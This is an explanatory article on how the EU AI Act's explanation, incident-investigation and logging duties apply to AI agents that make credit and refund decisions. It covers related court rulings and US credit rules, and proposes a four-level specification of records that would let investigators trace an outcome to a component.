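The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that decide whether a person is creditworthy. Parcel refunds aren't on the list, so suppose the delivery company also has an agent that decides which customers may pay in instalments.

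Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

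Mahale argues that the duty to explain doesn't extend to how the system produced its output. The company might satisfy the duty by explaining that the agent recommended a refusal, an employee approved it, and low income was the main ground. It might not have to show that low income led the agent to recommend refusal.

The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that this may limit the right's practical effect, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains an equivalent right.

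The dates create a further problem. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, because the standards and national authorities needed to apply them weren't ready. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general start date of 2 August 2026 didn't change:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
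| Explaining certain decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting and investigating serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging and technical documentation for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and technical documentation for AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Mahale puts the gap between the right to an explanation and the duty to keep records that could support one at about 16 months.

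The amended text leaves some doubt about whether anyone can use the right during those months, because it also postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A system already on the market before the postponed rules start comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A company could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't yet cover its agent. The opposing argument is that lawmakers postponed specific parts of the Act and didn't include Article 86. The same doubt applies to the duty to investigate incidents.

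### Investigating a serious incident

Providers, the companies that develop or commission AI systems and sell them under their own name, must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, they normally have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or certain other serious incidents.

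The provider must then investigate without delay. Under Article 73(6), it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For an agent, this could include deleting a note from its memory, changing its instructions or replacing its model. A removal test on a separate copy would leave the live system unchanged. The provider should save the original context and memory first, because an agent that keeps running may overwrite them.

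Mahale considers the Article 73 investigation the closest the Act comes to requiring an account of which part of a system caused an outcome, but the article doesn't specify what records the investigation should use.

### What the logs must contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* contains the postponed logging duty, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with traceability suited to their purpose. Mahale identifies three purposes for the logs: finding situations in which the system may present a risk, monitoring it after sale, and helping deployers monitor how it operates. A log could serve all three and still not show which document led to a particular decision. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so it would set none for the company's credit agent.

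Logs may also be deleted long before the other evidence. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but providers and deployers must keep logs for only six months at minimum. A customer who complains after seven months may find that the company still has a diagram of its agent but no record of the decision. Each company is responsible only for logs under its control, so the logs of a single run may be split among several companies, with no company holding all of them.

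Companies can keep logs for longer, but an agent's context may contain a lot of personal data, and the GDPR limits how long they can store it. Mahale says he hasn't analysed how the two laws interact.

Technical standards could settle what a log should contain. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. But when the European Commission requested a logging standard, it asked only that the standard cover every element of Article 12. Mahale calls this circular, and it leaves most of the detail open.

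The draft of that standard, prEN 18229-1, is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, published it for comment in May 2026. Mahale writes that drafts at this stage aren't public, but DIN, Germany's standards institute, sells this one as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from €90.50.

The draft has sections on choosing which events to log, storing the logs and protecting them. DIN also lists a table of "traceability levels", which might require more detail for some systems than for others. The headings for types of event closely follow the purposes in Article 12, such as identifying hazardous situations and monitoring systems after sale. None of these headings mentions tracing a decision to an input, although the detailed requirements could still require records that make this possible.

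*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the European draft builds on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. International committees develop the technical content, and the European standard connects it to the AI Act. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

### Explaining a refusal of credit

Data protection law already requires more than a general description of the system. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, which began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found that the customer wasn't creditworthy enough.

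The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation has to be understandable, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. Telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result may be enough. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

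A removal test or replay can supply this kind of explanation. The delivery company could change the customer's recorded income, run the credit agent again and report how the decision changed. A citation or a judge model's account wouldn't show this. The ruling's requirements are less clear for an input such as N, which contains other customers' ratings but no data about the person asking.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender therefore can't cite a plausible reason from the file if its agent decided on another basis.

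Redundancy makes it hard to identify the principal reasons for a decision. If low income and missed payments would each be enough for the credit agent to refuse an application, a lender relying on leave-one-out might report neither. Testing each one without the other would show that either was sufficient, which would give the lender good grounds for reporting both.

### A specification for the missing records

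Mahale proposes a list of records that would let an investigator work out afterwards which part of an agent caused an outcome. It has four levels. Level 0 is what the AI Act will require, which is technical documentation and logs with as much detail as the provider chooses. The other levels add twelve requirements:

| Purpose | Requirement | What the company records or arranges | Cost, as Mahale estimates it |
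|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: reconstruct the run | R1 | An identifier for the run, the order of its steps, and which step's output each one used | Extra labels |
| | R2 | The type of each step, such as a model call or a memory read | Extra labels |
| | R3 | The input and output of every step, or hashes of them with the content still retrievable | Storage that grows with the number of runs |
| | R4 | The rule that defines the outcome, which must not involve a model | Extra labels |
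| Level 2: replay the run | R5 | A key for every random draw, which depends on the step and not on the context | Free at the design stage, impossible to add later |
| | R6 | The model's token probabilities at each draw, or a sufficient summary | The most expensive |
| | R7 | The exact model, software and hardware | Extra labels |
| | R8 | Whether each tool is safe to run again | Extra labels |
| | R9 | The outside data that each tool read, and when | Storage that grows with the number of runs |
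| Level 3: withstand a challenge | R10 | Records of runs, kept as long as the technical documentation | A change of policy |
| | R11 | One company responsible for the whole run, or a shared identifier across all the companies involved | Agreement between companies |
| | R12 | The direction of each effect, and how often a calculated ratio was undefined | Extra labels |

For the refund agent, the rule in R4 could be that the outcome is a refund if the agent called the payment tool. The company would use R8 to mark that tool as unsafe to run again, so a replay couldn't pay the customer twice. It would use R9 to save the tracking page as it looked that day, before the parcel arrived.

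R6 could take a great deal of space. Suppose that the model chooses among 100,000 tokens, that each probability takes two bytes, and that the agent writes 5,000 tokens in a run. The company would have to store

100,000 × 2 × 5,000 = 1,000,000,000 bytes

or about one gigabyte per run. Keeping only the 20 most probable tokens at each point would need less than one megabyte, but an investigator could then match the random choices of the original and altered runs only approximately. Mahale says that leaving out R6 wouldn't make attribution impossible, but it would make the estimates less precise.

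A company that rents its model would need its provider's help with much of Level 2, because the provider controls the random draws and the hardware. R5 is especially urgent because if the software didn't record how it made its random choices during a run, nobody can add that information later.

Mahale describes Level 2 as the point at which an investigator can tell which component caused an outcome. That is true for the effects he wants to measure, which require the original run's random numbers. A company that has saved the context under R3 and can still query the same model can run a simpler test without R5 or R6, by deleting N and comparing the refund rates. This test can't separate N's direct effect from its effect through later steps.

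The specification also covers some audit claims better than others. R3 would help show what reached the model, but a hash is only one of the options for meeting it, so a company could use an ordinary log that it can edit. R1 links the steps within a run, but doesn't explicitly require the company to trace copies of N that the agent made in earlier sessions. The list doesn't require the company to keep the refund policy or the access labels that applied that day, so an auditor would need further records to decide whether R was a proper basis.

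No company has tried to follow the specification, and Mahale estimated its costs without measuring them. He suggests adding some of its requirements to documents that are already mandatory under the AI Act. For example, R5 to R7 and R9 would go into the plan for monitoring a system after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on that plan by 2 September 2027. A company could keep its own logs for longer under R10, but requiring all companies to do so would take a change in the law. R11 depends on every company that handles part of the run.
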